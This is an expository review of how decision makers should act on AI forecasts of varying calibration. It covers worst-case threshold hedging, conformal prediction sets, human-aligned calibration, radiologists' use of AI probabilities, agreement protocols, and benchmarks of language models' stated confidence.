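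This can change a decision about a yes-or-no event. Suppose a doctor knows only the base rate of illness, 0.21, and the original, calibrated system forecasts 0.30. Multiplying gives 0.21 × 0.30 = 0.063 for illness and 0.79 × 0.70 = 0.553 for health, which rescale to a 10 percent chance of illness. The doctor would then withhold treatment, although 30 percent of patients with this forecast are ill. The forecast already reflects the base rate, so the rule counts it twice. To avoid this, the doctor has to work out what the forecast adds to what they already know, the difficult assessment the rule was meant to spare them.

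### Moving the threshold when only a bound is known

Now suppose the clinic has no record and no opinion about the system, but knows that no forecast is off by more than 0.30, which means the maximum calibration error (MCE) is at most 0.30. Rothblum and Yona look for the threshold that minimizes worst-case regret across every population and every set of forecasts within that bound.

Let t be the usual decision threshold and α a bound on the forecast's calibration error, with α at most one half. How to choose an action depends on whether α bounds the maximum or the expected calibration error (ECE).

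| Error bounded by α | Usual threshold t | Threshold to use |
|---|---|---|
| MCE | Up to α/2 | 0 |
| MCE | α/2 to α | 2t − α |
| MCE | α to 1 − α | t |
| MCE | 1 − α to 1 − α/2 | 2t − (1 − α) |
| MCE | Above 1 − α/2 | 1 |
| ECE | Below α | 1 + α − α/t, or the lowest possible forecast if that is higher |
| ECE | α to 1 − α | t |
| ECE | Above 1 − α | α × t/(1 − t), or 1 if that is lower |

In the middle of the range, the usual threshold is already the best one. At a clinic where treatment carries a loss of 1 and an untreated illness a loss of 2.5, the threshold t is 0.4. If forecasts can be off by up to 0.30, one just below 0.4 could mean a true risk of 0.7, and withholding treatment would have an expected loss 2.5 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.75 higher than treating. A forecast just above 0.4 could mean a true risk of 0.1, and treating would have an expected loss 1 − 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.75 higher than withholding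 treatment. The two worst cases are equal, and moving the threshold either way makes one of them worse. The threshold already reflects the different losses from the two mistakes, so that difference doesn't call for extra caution here.

When the threshold is near 0, the worst-case losses from treating and not treating differ because a risk can't be negative. At the original clinic, where the threshold is 0.2, a patient with a forecast just below it could have a true risk of 0.5, and not treating them would lose 1.50. If the forecast is just above the threshold, the true risk can't be less than 0, so treating loses at most 1.00. Lowering the threshold to 2 × 0.2 − 0.30 = 0.10 reduces the worst-case loss from not treating to 1.00 as well. Any lower threshold has the same overall worst case, so the formula gives the smallest change that minimizes the worst-case loss. The same reasoning applies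 near 1, where the true risk can be further below the forecast than above it.

With a threshold of 0.10, the clinic treats both groups. If the true rates are 0.25 and 0.60, this lowers its cost per patient by 0.125, from 1.125 to 1.00. If the forecasts are right, it raises the cost by 0.20, from 0.80 to 1.00.

Even when the ECE is bounded, the errors could be concentrated on a few patients, whose true risk could then be as high as 1. For the same α, the ECE formula therefore moves the threshold further than the MCE formula. But a system's ECE is usually lower than its MCE. The clinic's ECE is 0.215, which gives a threshold of 0.14. The group with a forecast of 0.12 still goes untreated, so the clinic gains nothing from changing the threshold.

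### Hedging on brain-injury data

Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on 2,159 patients from two trials of a treatment for traumatic brain injury. Twenty-three percent of the patients had died within six months. They fitted a logistic regression to 80 percent of the patients. On the rest, the model was well calibrated and ranked patients fairly well (an AUC of about 0.8).

The researchers first gave each formula the error measured on the test patients, over 100 random splits of the data. The ECE version raised utility slightly on average, but the MCE version often reduced it. The model predicted a high risk for few patients, so its largest errors were in that range. The MCE formula allows for errors of that size at every risk level, so it overrode good forecasts for low-risk patients.

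They then varied the amount of training data and the assumed error, using the ECE version. Hedging helped models trained on few patients, but with more training data, assuming a large error greatly reduced utility. These results average over all decision thresholds from 0 to 1, so thresholds near 1 count as much as the low ones that are more common in medicine.

The most favourable result for hedging came from patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen by the time they reached hospital. The researchers left this variable out of the model, and the model's forecasts were much less accurate for these patients. At some thresholds, using it was worse than treating everyone or no one. Hedging with an assumed ECE of 0.2 almost eliminated this harm. But a hospital would have had to choose 0.2 without seeing these results, and the earlier tests show that too large a value can lead to worse decisions.

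### Best-responding to a worst-case belief

A bound limits the size of the errors. A user may instead know that errors cancel out in certain groups of cases, which is the kind of partial guarantee that Kiyani and colleagues consider. When forecasts are decision calibrated, best response already has the highest worst-case utility. When the guarantee is weaker, the best policy has two steps:

1. For each forecast v, find a worst-case belief, the probability p that makes V(p) + p × s(v) as small as possible. Here V(p) is the expected utility of the best action at probability p, and s(v) is a weighted sum of the tests that the forecasts are known to pass. An optimisation chooses the weights so that the beliefs pass the same tests.
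2. Best respond to that belief instead of to the forecast.

The rule is simplest when forecasts have been recalibrated in bins, so that the average forecast in each bin equals the observed frequency. The worst case is then that everyone in a bin has the same risk, because the decision maker could exploit any differences. That shared risk is the bin's average, so the decision maker chooses the best action for that average.

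Suppose the clinic knows only that its forecasts are right on average over all patients. All patients then fall in a single bin with an average of 0.21, so the clinic treats everyone, at a cost of 1.00. Trusting the individual forecasts would cost 0.80 if they were right. But the true rates could also be 0.42 for patients with the lower forecast and 0 for those with the higher one. The average would still be 0.21, but trusting the forecasts would cost 1.55.

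Ordinary training can also provide a partial guarantee. If a model's last layer is linear and training has minimised its squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues used this property to test the robust rule on two public datasets. One task was to set a bike-sharing scheme's daily capacity using a forecast of ridership, and the other was to decide how much to invest using a forecast of Californian house values. They measured average utility on ordinary test data and on data altered to be as bad as possible for one of the two policies while keeping the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts.

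| Test data | Bikes: best response | Bikes: robust rule | Housing: best response | Housing: robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Worst case for robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

The robust rule loses 2 percent of utility on ordinary bike data and 4 percent on ordinary housing data. In the worst case for best response, it gains 5 percent on the bike data and 7 percent on the housing data. These results confirm the theory, but they don't show how often real data come close to the worst case, because the researchers constructed that case. In the housing test, the largest of the three investments is never the best one at the costs they chose, even at the highest house value, so the test has only two useful options.

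### Prediction sets for people who want a guarantee

All these methods aim for a good average result, but a risk-averse person may prefer a result they can count on with, say, 90 percent probability. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that such a person can do just as well by replacing the forecast probabilities with a well-chosen *prediction set*, a set of outcomes that includes the true one with the required probability. The best policy is then the max-min rule, which picks the action whose worst result across the set is best.

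*Conformal prediction* can build these sets from any model. It scores how surprising the true outcome was in each of a set of past cases, and finds a cut-off that about 90 percent of the scores fall below. The set for a new case contains every outcome whose score is below the cut-off, so it should include the true outcome about 90 percent of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although poor probabilities make the sets less useful. It does require new cases to resemble the past ones, and the 90 percent is an average over all cases, so the rate can be lower for a particular group.

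The researchers tested the approach on chest X-rays that were normal or showed pneumonia, COVID-19 or another lung opacity. The possible actions were doing nothing, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. Best response to recalibrated forecasts had the highest average utility, but it chose to do nothing for more than 60 percent of the COVID-19 patients. With sets meant to miss the true condition 2 percent of the time, the researchers' method reduced this to under 10 percent and lowered average utility by less than 5 percent. In a test on film recommendations, their method recommended 75 percent fewer films that users disliked, but average utility fell by 15 percent.

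The COVID-19 result partly reflects the researchers' choice of utilities. Doing nothing for a COVID-19 patient is 8 points worse than further testing, and testing a healthy person is 6 points worse than doing nothing. Because these losses are close, best response means doing nothing for a patient with a 40 percent chance of having COVID-19 and a 60 percent chance of being healthy. A hospital that considers this unacceptable could assign a larger loss to missed cases, and best response would then mean doing nothing only when the chance of COVID-19 is lower.

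The max-min rule has a different problem because it ignores outcomes outside the set. Suppose the original clinic wants a result it can count on with 85 percent probability. Among patients with a forecast of 0.12, 88 percent are well, so the set can leave out illness, and a clinic following the rule doesn't treat them. It would make the same choice if the loss from an untreated illness were 5,000 instead of 5.

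Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this for people who care about average losses. If the set misses the true outcome with probability at most α, an action's worst-case expected loss is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. With α = 0.15, leaving a patient untreated scores 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, and treatment scores 1, so the clinic still doesn't treat. If an untreated illness cost 50, leaving the patient untreated would score 7.5 and the clinic would treat.

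Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test with the losses for severe mistakes multiplied by ten. The max-min method's losses rose sharply as α grew. Their corrected method almost eliminated the worst mistakes, but best response, which trusts the recalibrated forecasts, still had a slightly lower average loss.

More generally, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it's unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to what decision makers want. In the clinic, a patient with a forecast of 0.12 and one with 0.30 can both get a set containing "well" and "ill", although the best action for each differs.

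Economists have reached a similar rule by studying confidence sets. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, consider an analyst who recommends an action along with a *certificate*, an upper limit on the action's loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. The analyst can take a confidence set for the unknown quantities, choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the set, and use that loss as the certificate. They prove that this method can match or improve on any other, because every certificate implies a confidence set.

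The person who receives the recommendation doesn't need to understand the analysis. If losses range from 0 to 1 and a safe option has a loss of C, they can adopt the recommendation when the certificate is at most C and take the safe option otherwise. Their expected loss is then at most C + α(1 − C). For the clinic, the safe option is to treat everyone, which has a loss of 1.00 out of a possible 5, so C is 0.2. With 95 percent certificates, α is 0.05 and the expected loss is at most 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 1.20 per patient on the original scale. Andrews and Chen suggest that an analyst could back the certificate with insurance that pays 1 whenever the loss exceeds it, for a premium of α.

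They also apply the idea to choosing which language model should answer a query, using noisy estimates of each model's quality. In some cases, the model with the highest estimated payoff doesn't have the best guarantee, because another model's payoff is known more precisely.

### Whether worst-case rules are too cautious

The worst-case rules all give up some utility when the forecasts are good, and critics can reasonably question planning for an unlikely worst case. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) shows that the loss can remain even when every forecaster is calibrated. A decision maker who prepares for the worst errors consistent with several calibrated forecasts can have a lower benchmark than a Bayesian who knows how to combine them.

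The examples show roughly how likely the bad case has to be for hedging to be the better choice. The clinic loses 0.20 by hedging if the forecasts are right and gains 0.125 if they are wrong, so hedging is better on average only if the probability that they are wrong is above 0.62, the same figure as in the Bayesian calculation. For the two public datasets, the worst case for best response would have to occur at least 37 percent of the time for bikes and 45 percent for housing. These are high probabilities for a case that an adversary designed.

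A clinic that hedges is acting as though the probability that the system is wrong were above 0.62. Defenders of worst-case rules can answer that the rules are for people who can't put a number on that probability. But a clinic in that position still has to choose, and if a probability above 0.62 seems too high on reflection, it shouldn't hedge.

The objection is weaker against Rothblum and Yona's rule than against one that considers only the worst possible utility. Without any guarantee about the forecasts, a worst-case rule would ignore them entirely. Rothblum and Yona's rule is based on regret, so it also counts the benefit lost by ignoring good forecasts. It doesn't change the threshold in the middle of the range, so hedging loses nothing there. Near the ends, the decision depends heavily on the assumed bound on forecast error. The clinic changes its policy only if it assumes an error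 above 0.28, but the harm comes from an error of 0.13 in the first group, so a more accurate bound for that group would have been too small to trigger the hedge.

Andrews and Chen propose that someone who has a prior but doesn't fully trust it should minimise a weighted average of the expected loss under the prior and the worst-case loss. For a decision-maker who is optimistic about the analyst, the best policy is usually to adopt a recommendation whenever its certificate is below the loss from the safe option, and to adopt it only some of the time when the certificate is somewhat higher. The more weight they put on the worst case, the less often they adopt in this higher range. With enough weight, they may always choose the safe option.

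Hedging can also be temporary. The clinic could treat everyone until it has outcomes for about 290 patients with a forecast of 0.12, provided it can still find out which treated patients were ill. That would take about 580 patients in all. If the forecasts turn out to be right, waiting to act on them will have added 116 to the total loss, as much as 23 untreated illnesses would. If the true rates are 0.25 and 0.60, waiting will have reduced the total loss by about 73, and the clinic will have the record it needs to recalibrate.

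## When the decision maker knows something the forecast leaves out

A doctor usually knows things about a patient that an AI system doesn't, and a judge who receives a risk score has also heard from the defendant. The optimality theorem for calibrated forecasts doesn't cover these decision makers, because they can decide differently in two cases with the same forecast, such as by treating one patient with a forecast of 0.12 but not another.

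Suppose the clinic's AI system uses only a blood test, while the doctor checks for fever and worries about the patients who have one. A harmless infection can raise the test result and cause a fever, so patients with both signs usually have just the infection. Patients with only one of the signs are more likely to have the illness.

| Forecast | Doctor | Patients | Actually ill | True risk | Best action |
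|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Unworried | 400 | 8 | 0.02 | Don't treat |
| 0.12 | Worried | 100 | 52 | 0.52 | Treat |
| 0.30 | Unworried | 200 | 108 | 0.54 | Treat |
| 0.30 | Worried | 300 | 42 | 0.14 | Don't treat |

The forecasts are still calibrated, since 60 of the 500 patients with a forecast of 0.12 are ill, as are 150 of the 500 with a forecast of 0.30. The doctor's worry is also informative, because 23.5 percent of the patients who cause it are ill, compared with 19 percent of the others. Trusting the forecasts alone gives a loss of 0.80 per patient, as before, while taking the best action in each row gives a loss of 0.55. But the best policy is odd, because a worried doctor should treat if the forecast is low and hold back if it is high.

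### Why trusting higher confidence more can fail

Few doctors would think of that policy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational person's decisions are *monotone*, meaning that more confidence, whether the AI's or their own, never switches them from acting to not acting. The best monotone policy for the clinic treats everyone except patients with both a low forecast and an unworried doctor. Its loss is 0.64 per patient, 0.09 more than that of the best policy overall.

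They prove that in infinitely many problems like this, no monotone policy is optimal, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true risk. This can happen even when the AI gives the exact probability of the outcome given its inputs. If the blood test has only two possible results, the clinic's system already gives that exact probability, so training it on more blood tests wouldn't help.

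"Rational" is debatable here, because a doctor who had seen the table would treat the right patients, and that would be rational under decision theory. The assumption is better understood as a claim about how people behave without such a table, and some evidence supports it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people who guessed the period of a painting, whether a comment was sarcastic, which US city a photograph showed, or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The higher the AI's confidence in an answer, the more people moved towards it, however confident they had been at first.

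### Human-alignment

An AI's forecasts are *aligned* with a person's confidence if the event never becomes less frequent when either rises and the other doesn't fall. The *maximum alignment error* is the largest violation of this order. In the clinic it is 0.54 − 0.14 = 0.40, because patients with a forecast of 0.30 are at much lower risk when the doctor is worried. The *expected alignment error* is the average violation over all pairs of groups that can be compared this way, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero.

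If the forecasts are perfectly aligned, some monotone policy is optimal. If no violation of alignment is larger than α, the best monotone policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most α × (B + 1.5H), where B and H are the benefit and harm of treatment used in the threshold rule. This bound can be very loose. For the clinic it is 0.40 × 5.5 = 2.2 per patient, while the actual shortfall is 0.09.

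One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, with the person's confidence levels as the subgroups. The argument is short:

1. Within each confidence level, the event happens in a share b of the cases with forecast b.
2. The true risk therefore equals the forecast, whatever the person's confidence.
3. So a higher forecast always means a higher risk, and a change in the person's confidence at the same forecast makes no difference. Neither can violate the order.

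If calibration holds only to within α/2 in each group, two groups can be in the wrong order by at most α.

For the clinic, this means replacing the two forecasts with the four true risks in the table. The doctor can then trust the forecast again, because it already accounts for their worry. But the system needs the doctor's opinion before it can produce that forecast, and it needs more data. Three levels of confidence and eight ranges of forecasts make 24 groups, and at the 220 cases per group that Simeone's formula requires for a margin of 0.10, that is about 5,300 cases. The forecast still leaves out anything the doctor knows beyond "worried" or "unworried", such as the patient's age. Multicalibration is more than alignment requires, since alignment concerns only the order of the risks, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suspect that a method designed for alignment could need less data.

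In all four of their tasks, people did better after seeing the AI's confidence than they had on their own. They did better than the AI alone only when identifying cities, the task with the fewest alignment violations. This fits the theory but doesn't establish it, because there were only four tasks and they also differed in many other ways.

### The card game

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tests the effect of alignment directly, in an online game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and said how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Each correct final guess won a point, worth 12 pence, and each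 wrong one lost a point.

The AI's probability of red was always a multiple of 1/13. For each value, the game used two piles, one with more red cards than that probability implied and one with equally fewer, so the AI was right on average. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. One group saw samples biased towards the AI's probability. If the pile had more red cards than the AI implied, the game favoured showing black cards at odds of four to one, and if it had fewer, it favoured red ones. At any given AI probability, these participants therefore tended to be more confident of red when red was less common. Another group saw samples with the opposite bias, and another saw fair samples.

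The last group saw samples with the same bias as the least aligned group, but with a recalibrated AI. The researchers had recalibrated it within each of four levels of human confidence, using data from 302 of the 703 participants. Each of the four groups had about 100 people.

| Cards shown | Expected alignment error | Maximum alignment error | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
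| Fair sample | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's figure | 0.0007 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI's figure | 0.0069 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards it, with the AI recalibrated | 0.0024 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Before recalibration, the least aligned group had the lowest measured calibration error, so poor calibration can't explain its results. Recalibration cut the group's expected alignment error to about a third of its original value. The paper's text reads "by a third", which doesn't match its figures.

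Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted a guess as right if it matched the more common colour in the pile. When people's first guess was wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to finish with the right colour than those in the least aligned group. People in those two groups were also 1 or 2 points less likely to keep a first guess that was right. Recalibrating the AI raised the share of right final guesses by only 2 points, whether the first guess was right or wrong, and the evidence for an improvement after wrong first guesses was weak, at odds of 2.6 to 1.

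The 15-point difference probably overstates the effect of alignment itself. Biasing the cards towards the AI's figure also makes people agree with the AI more often, so the AI had fewer chances to contradict a wrong guess. The theorem doesn't explain the difference either, because the best monotone policy would have done almost equally well in every group. The bias in the cards is the same before and after recalibration, so that comparison is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. The researchers expect a larger gain from finer bins or more data.

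### Learning from experience

A doctor who starts without the clinic's table could in principle learn it from outcomes. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that alignment makes this faster. If a person has four levels of confidence and the AI has 13 possible forecasts, then without alignment the person has to learn the right action for each of 52 combinations. With perfect alignment, the best policy is a threshold on the AI's forecast for each level of the person's confidence, so the person has to learn only four numbers.

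Suppose there are k levels of human confidence and m possible forecasts. If misalignment is possible, any learner's total regret over T cases can be at least of the order of √(kmT). Under perfect alignment, the researchers' algorithm keeps total regret to the order of √(kT log T), which doesn't depend on m. With 100 possible forecasts and 1,000 cases, the first bound is 10 times √(kT) and the second is about 2.6 times √(kT), ignoring constants.

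They also ran the algorithm on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. It learned faster than a method that treated every combination separately, except on the income-guessing task. None of the groups or tasks was perfectly aligned, but the algorithm requires only a weaker condition, that the true risk rises with the forecast at each level of human confidence. The income task violated this condition, and so does the clinic. Among patients who worry the doctor, the risk falls from 0.52 to 0.14 as the forecast rises. A learner that looked only for thresholds would end up treating all of these patients and keep losing 0.09 per patient.

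These results are for an algorithm, and people may learn more slowly. The algorithm also needs to be given the outcome whichever action it takes, which isn't always possible. For example, a bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

### How radiologists combine AI forecasts with their own judgment

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2023, on how experts use such forecasts. In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from an AI system called CheXpert, or both. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some assessed the same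 patient with and without the AI, in most cases at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the first reading.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participating radiologists, although its only input was the X-ray. Clinical history reduced the participants' average error by 4 percent, but the AI's probabilities didn't reduce it, and assessments took 4 percent longer with them.

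After seeing the AI's probabilities, the radiologists moved their own about 18 percent closer to them, so they weren't ignoring the AI. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out. A Bayesian who understood the AI wouldn't show this pattern, because extra information can't make their decisions worse on average.

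To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a formula in which people may give the wrong weight to each source. The odds of an abnormality are p/(1 − p), and the formula works with their logarithm:

final log-odds = b × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI's forecast) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI is to give this forecast when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. A Bayesian sets b and d to 1 and calculates the ratio given their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, with estimates of 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. They also treated the AI's forecast as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

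Underweighting the AI's forecast can't by itself explain the harm, because someone who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, and moving too little is better than not moving. Neglecting the overlap between the AI's information and their own can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose 21 percent of patients have an abnormality, and for one patient a radiologist's own estimate is 0.60 and the AI's is 0.30. A radiologist who treats the AI's forecast as independent evidence counts it in favour of the abnormality, because 0.30 is above the base rate. With the estimated weights, their probability rises to 0.62. It should usually fall, because the AI's lower estimate is based on the same image. In the experiment, radiologists raised their probabilities on average when the AI's forecast was between 0.2 and 0.6, where the Bayesian calculation would have lowered them.

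The researchers estimate that neglecting the overlap leads radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments, and in those cases the AI increased their average error. The same double counting made Morris's multiplication rule give wrong results when the doctor knew only the base rate.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually leave a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its forecast. For one common abnormality, if a missed diagnosis is harmful enough, the best policy gives about half the cases to radiologists, mostly without the AI. If radiologists correctly combined the forecast with what they already knew, the best policy would give many more cases to a radiologist with the AI. The AI system, CheXpert, dates from 2019, and a more accurate one would change these shares. A hospital could also let the AI combine its estimate with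 the radiologist's, as multicalibration does, but the researchers warn that radiologists might then report their opinions strategically.

### Who gains from the AI's help

Although the average effect was close to zero, 48 percent of the radiologists did better with the AI. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) examines what distinguishes people who gain. In the study, 732 people gave the probability that each of 160 photographed people was over 21. In half of the rounds, some participants saw the estimate of a calibrated AI, which they knew was better than the average person but worse than the best.

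The researchers measured each person's ability by the share of faces they judged correctly without help, and calibration by how close their average confidence was to that share. The miscalibration here is therefore the person's, not the AI's. People with low ability gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, an increase of one standard deviation in calibration raised the gain by 20 percent. Those who did poorly and knew it gained the most, presumably because they knew when to defer to the AI.

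Less able people also tended to be worse calibrated, which limited what they gained from the AI. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone were calibrated, the AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers by nearly twice as much. They calculated this from their model without training anyone to be better calibrated, and people who judge their own ability well may differ in other ways that help them use advice.

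Martin reports in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that the findings replicate with professional radiologists. The evidence on ability is less consistent, since Agarwal and colleagues note that neither experience nor accuracy without help reliably predicts which radiologists gain from it.

### Exchanging estimates until they agree

Instead of giving one forecast and leaving the doctor to combine it with what they know, an AI system could hold a conversation. The idea goes back to a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which says that two Bayesians who start with the same beliefs can't knowingly disagree about a probability. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the shared starting beliefs with calibration. Their procedure has three steps:

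1. The AI states a probability.
2. The doctor replies with their own estimate, taking the AI's into account.
3. The AI revises its estimate in light of the reply, and they continue until the two estimates are within some tolerance ε.

Each new estimate must be calibrated within each group of cases where the other side's last estimate was the same. Each round then lowers the average squared error, so the conversation has to end, just as Zhao and colleagues' recalibration algorithm does. If the two sides still disagree by more than ε in a share δ of cases, the next round lowers the error by at least δε². The error is always between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds.

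In the clinic, the AI and the doctor agree after one exchange. The AI forecasts 0.30. A doctor who has found a fever, and knows how a fever changes the probability at that forecast, replies 0.14. The AI can infer the fever from the reply, so it changes its forecast to 0.14. Over all patients, the average squared error falls from 0.158 to 0.119, although neither side has described its evidence. In another version of the procedure, the doctor only has to name the action they would take, instead of giving a probability.

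A developer can build an algorithm that keeps the AI's estimates calibrated in the way the procedure requires, but the doctor has to calibrate their own estimates unaided. This is easier than being a perfect Bayesian, but the radiologists who treated the AI's forecast as independent evidence would probably fail to do it. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the procedure on people.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the two sides have pooled what they know. Suppose the doctor and the AI each see a different test, each test is positive half the time regardless of the other, and a patient is ill exactly when the results differ. Both put the chance of illness at 0.5, so they agree at once, although they could diagnose every patient by comparing results. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Globus-Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that rules this out. Whenever a rule that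 uses both sides' information can beat a constant forecast, a rule that uses only one side's information must be able to beat it too. Rules that add a separate contribution from each side meet this condition, so the agreed forecasts can eventually do about as well as the best rule of that kind.

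## How people act on AI confidence that is too high or too low

Exchanging estimates works only if both sides' estimates are calibrated. Many people now get advice from language models, whose confidence can be much higher or lower than their accuracy, and have to decide for themselves how much of an answer to believe.

### How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

A language model can express confidence as a number, such as 80 percent, or in words, such as "I'm fairly sure". It also calculates a probability for each word it might write next, and developers can use these probabilities to work out how likely the model was to give its answer. Chatbot users normally see confidence expressed only in words.

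Researchers mostly test the probabilities that models state, because they can ask any model for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its probabilities were close to 25 percent or above 80 percent.

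Five of the models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score from guessing among the four options with 25 percent confidence each time. Because the Brier score also penalises lack of information, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is a better guide to over- and underconfidence. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial puzzles and the words from books.

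Underconfidence also appears on other easy tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models with a quiz about charts and tables, with 102 scored answers per model.

| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
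| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |

A gap of a point or two could be chance with so few answers. In a harder test, five of these models and GLM-5.3 answered questions by linking facts from several financial documents. On questions that took five steps, with the relevant files mixed in among others, they were right 38 to 71 percent of the time. Sánchez, who works for an AI company, reports that the models were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. An automated grader produced the accuracy figures, and an audit found that some of the conclusions depend on how it marked the answers.

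Confidence was much further from accuracy in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling, with a probability for each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly posed, and the model then worked on the other 87 for up to three weeks.

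| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Someone who trusted the forecasts would have expected the model to solve about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it solved 9. The expected calibration error was 0.513. The forecasts were still useful for choosing which conjectures to work on, because the model solved 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance of success and only 5 of the other 70.

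There were only nine successes, and five of them came from two arguments that each settled several related conjectures, so the evidence for good ranking is weaker than it looks. The overconfidence may be partly due to how the list was made. When a model picks problems because its estimates for them are high, it tends to pick those it has overestimated. The gap would probably be smaller on a list that mathematicians chose.

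On some tasks, a model's stated confidence doesn't even help rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, confidence either had no relation to whether the answer was right or was higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a confidence number was a better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right. The paper cites work by Xie and colleagues, who report that models tend to be calibrated after learning to imitate examples and become overconfident in later training that rewards good answers.

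Users can't derive one general correction from these results, because GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly calibrated on average when reading charts, but its Ultra version was 51 points too confident about conjectures. Published calibration figures don't provide one either, because each describes one set of questions. For example, Scale AI reports each model's calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) adds that such figures miss failures in AI agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, check their work or ask for help. An overconfident agent will check its work too little, even if nobody asks it how confident it is.

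### What people infer from words

Most people have to judge a chatbot's confidence from how it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this, using answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. The 301 participants read a question and the model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which participants didn't see.

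People's estimates of how likely the models were to be right were much less well calibrated than the models' internal probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. People were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, the usual measure of this, was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' probabilities and about 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates, where 0.5 is guessing.

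The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

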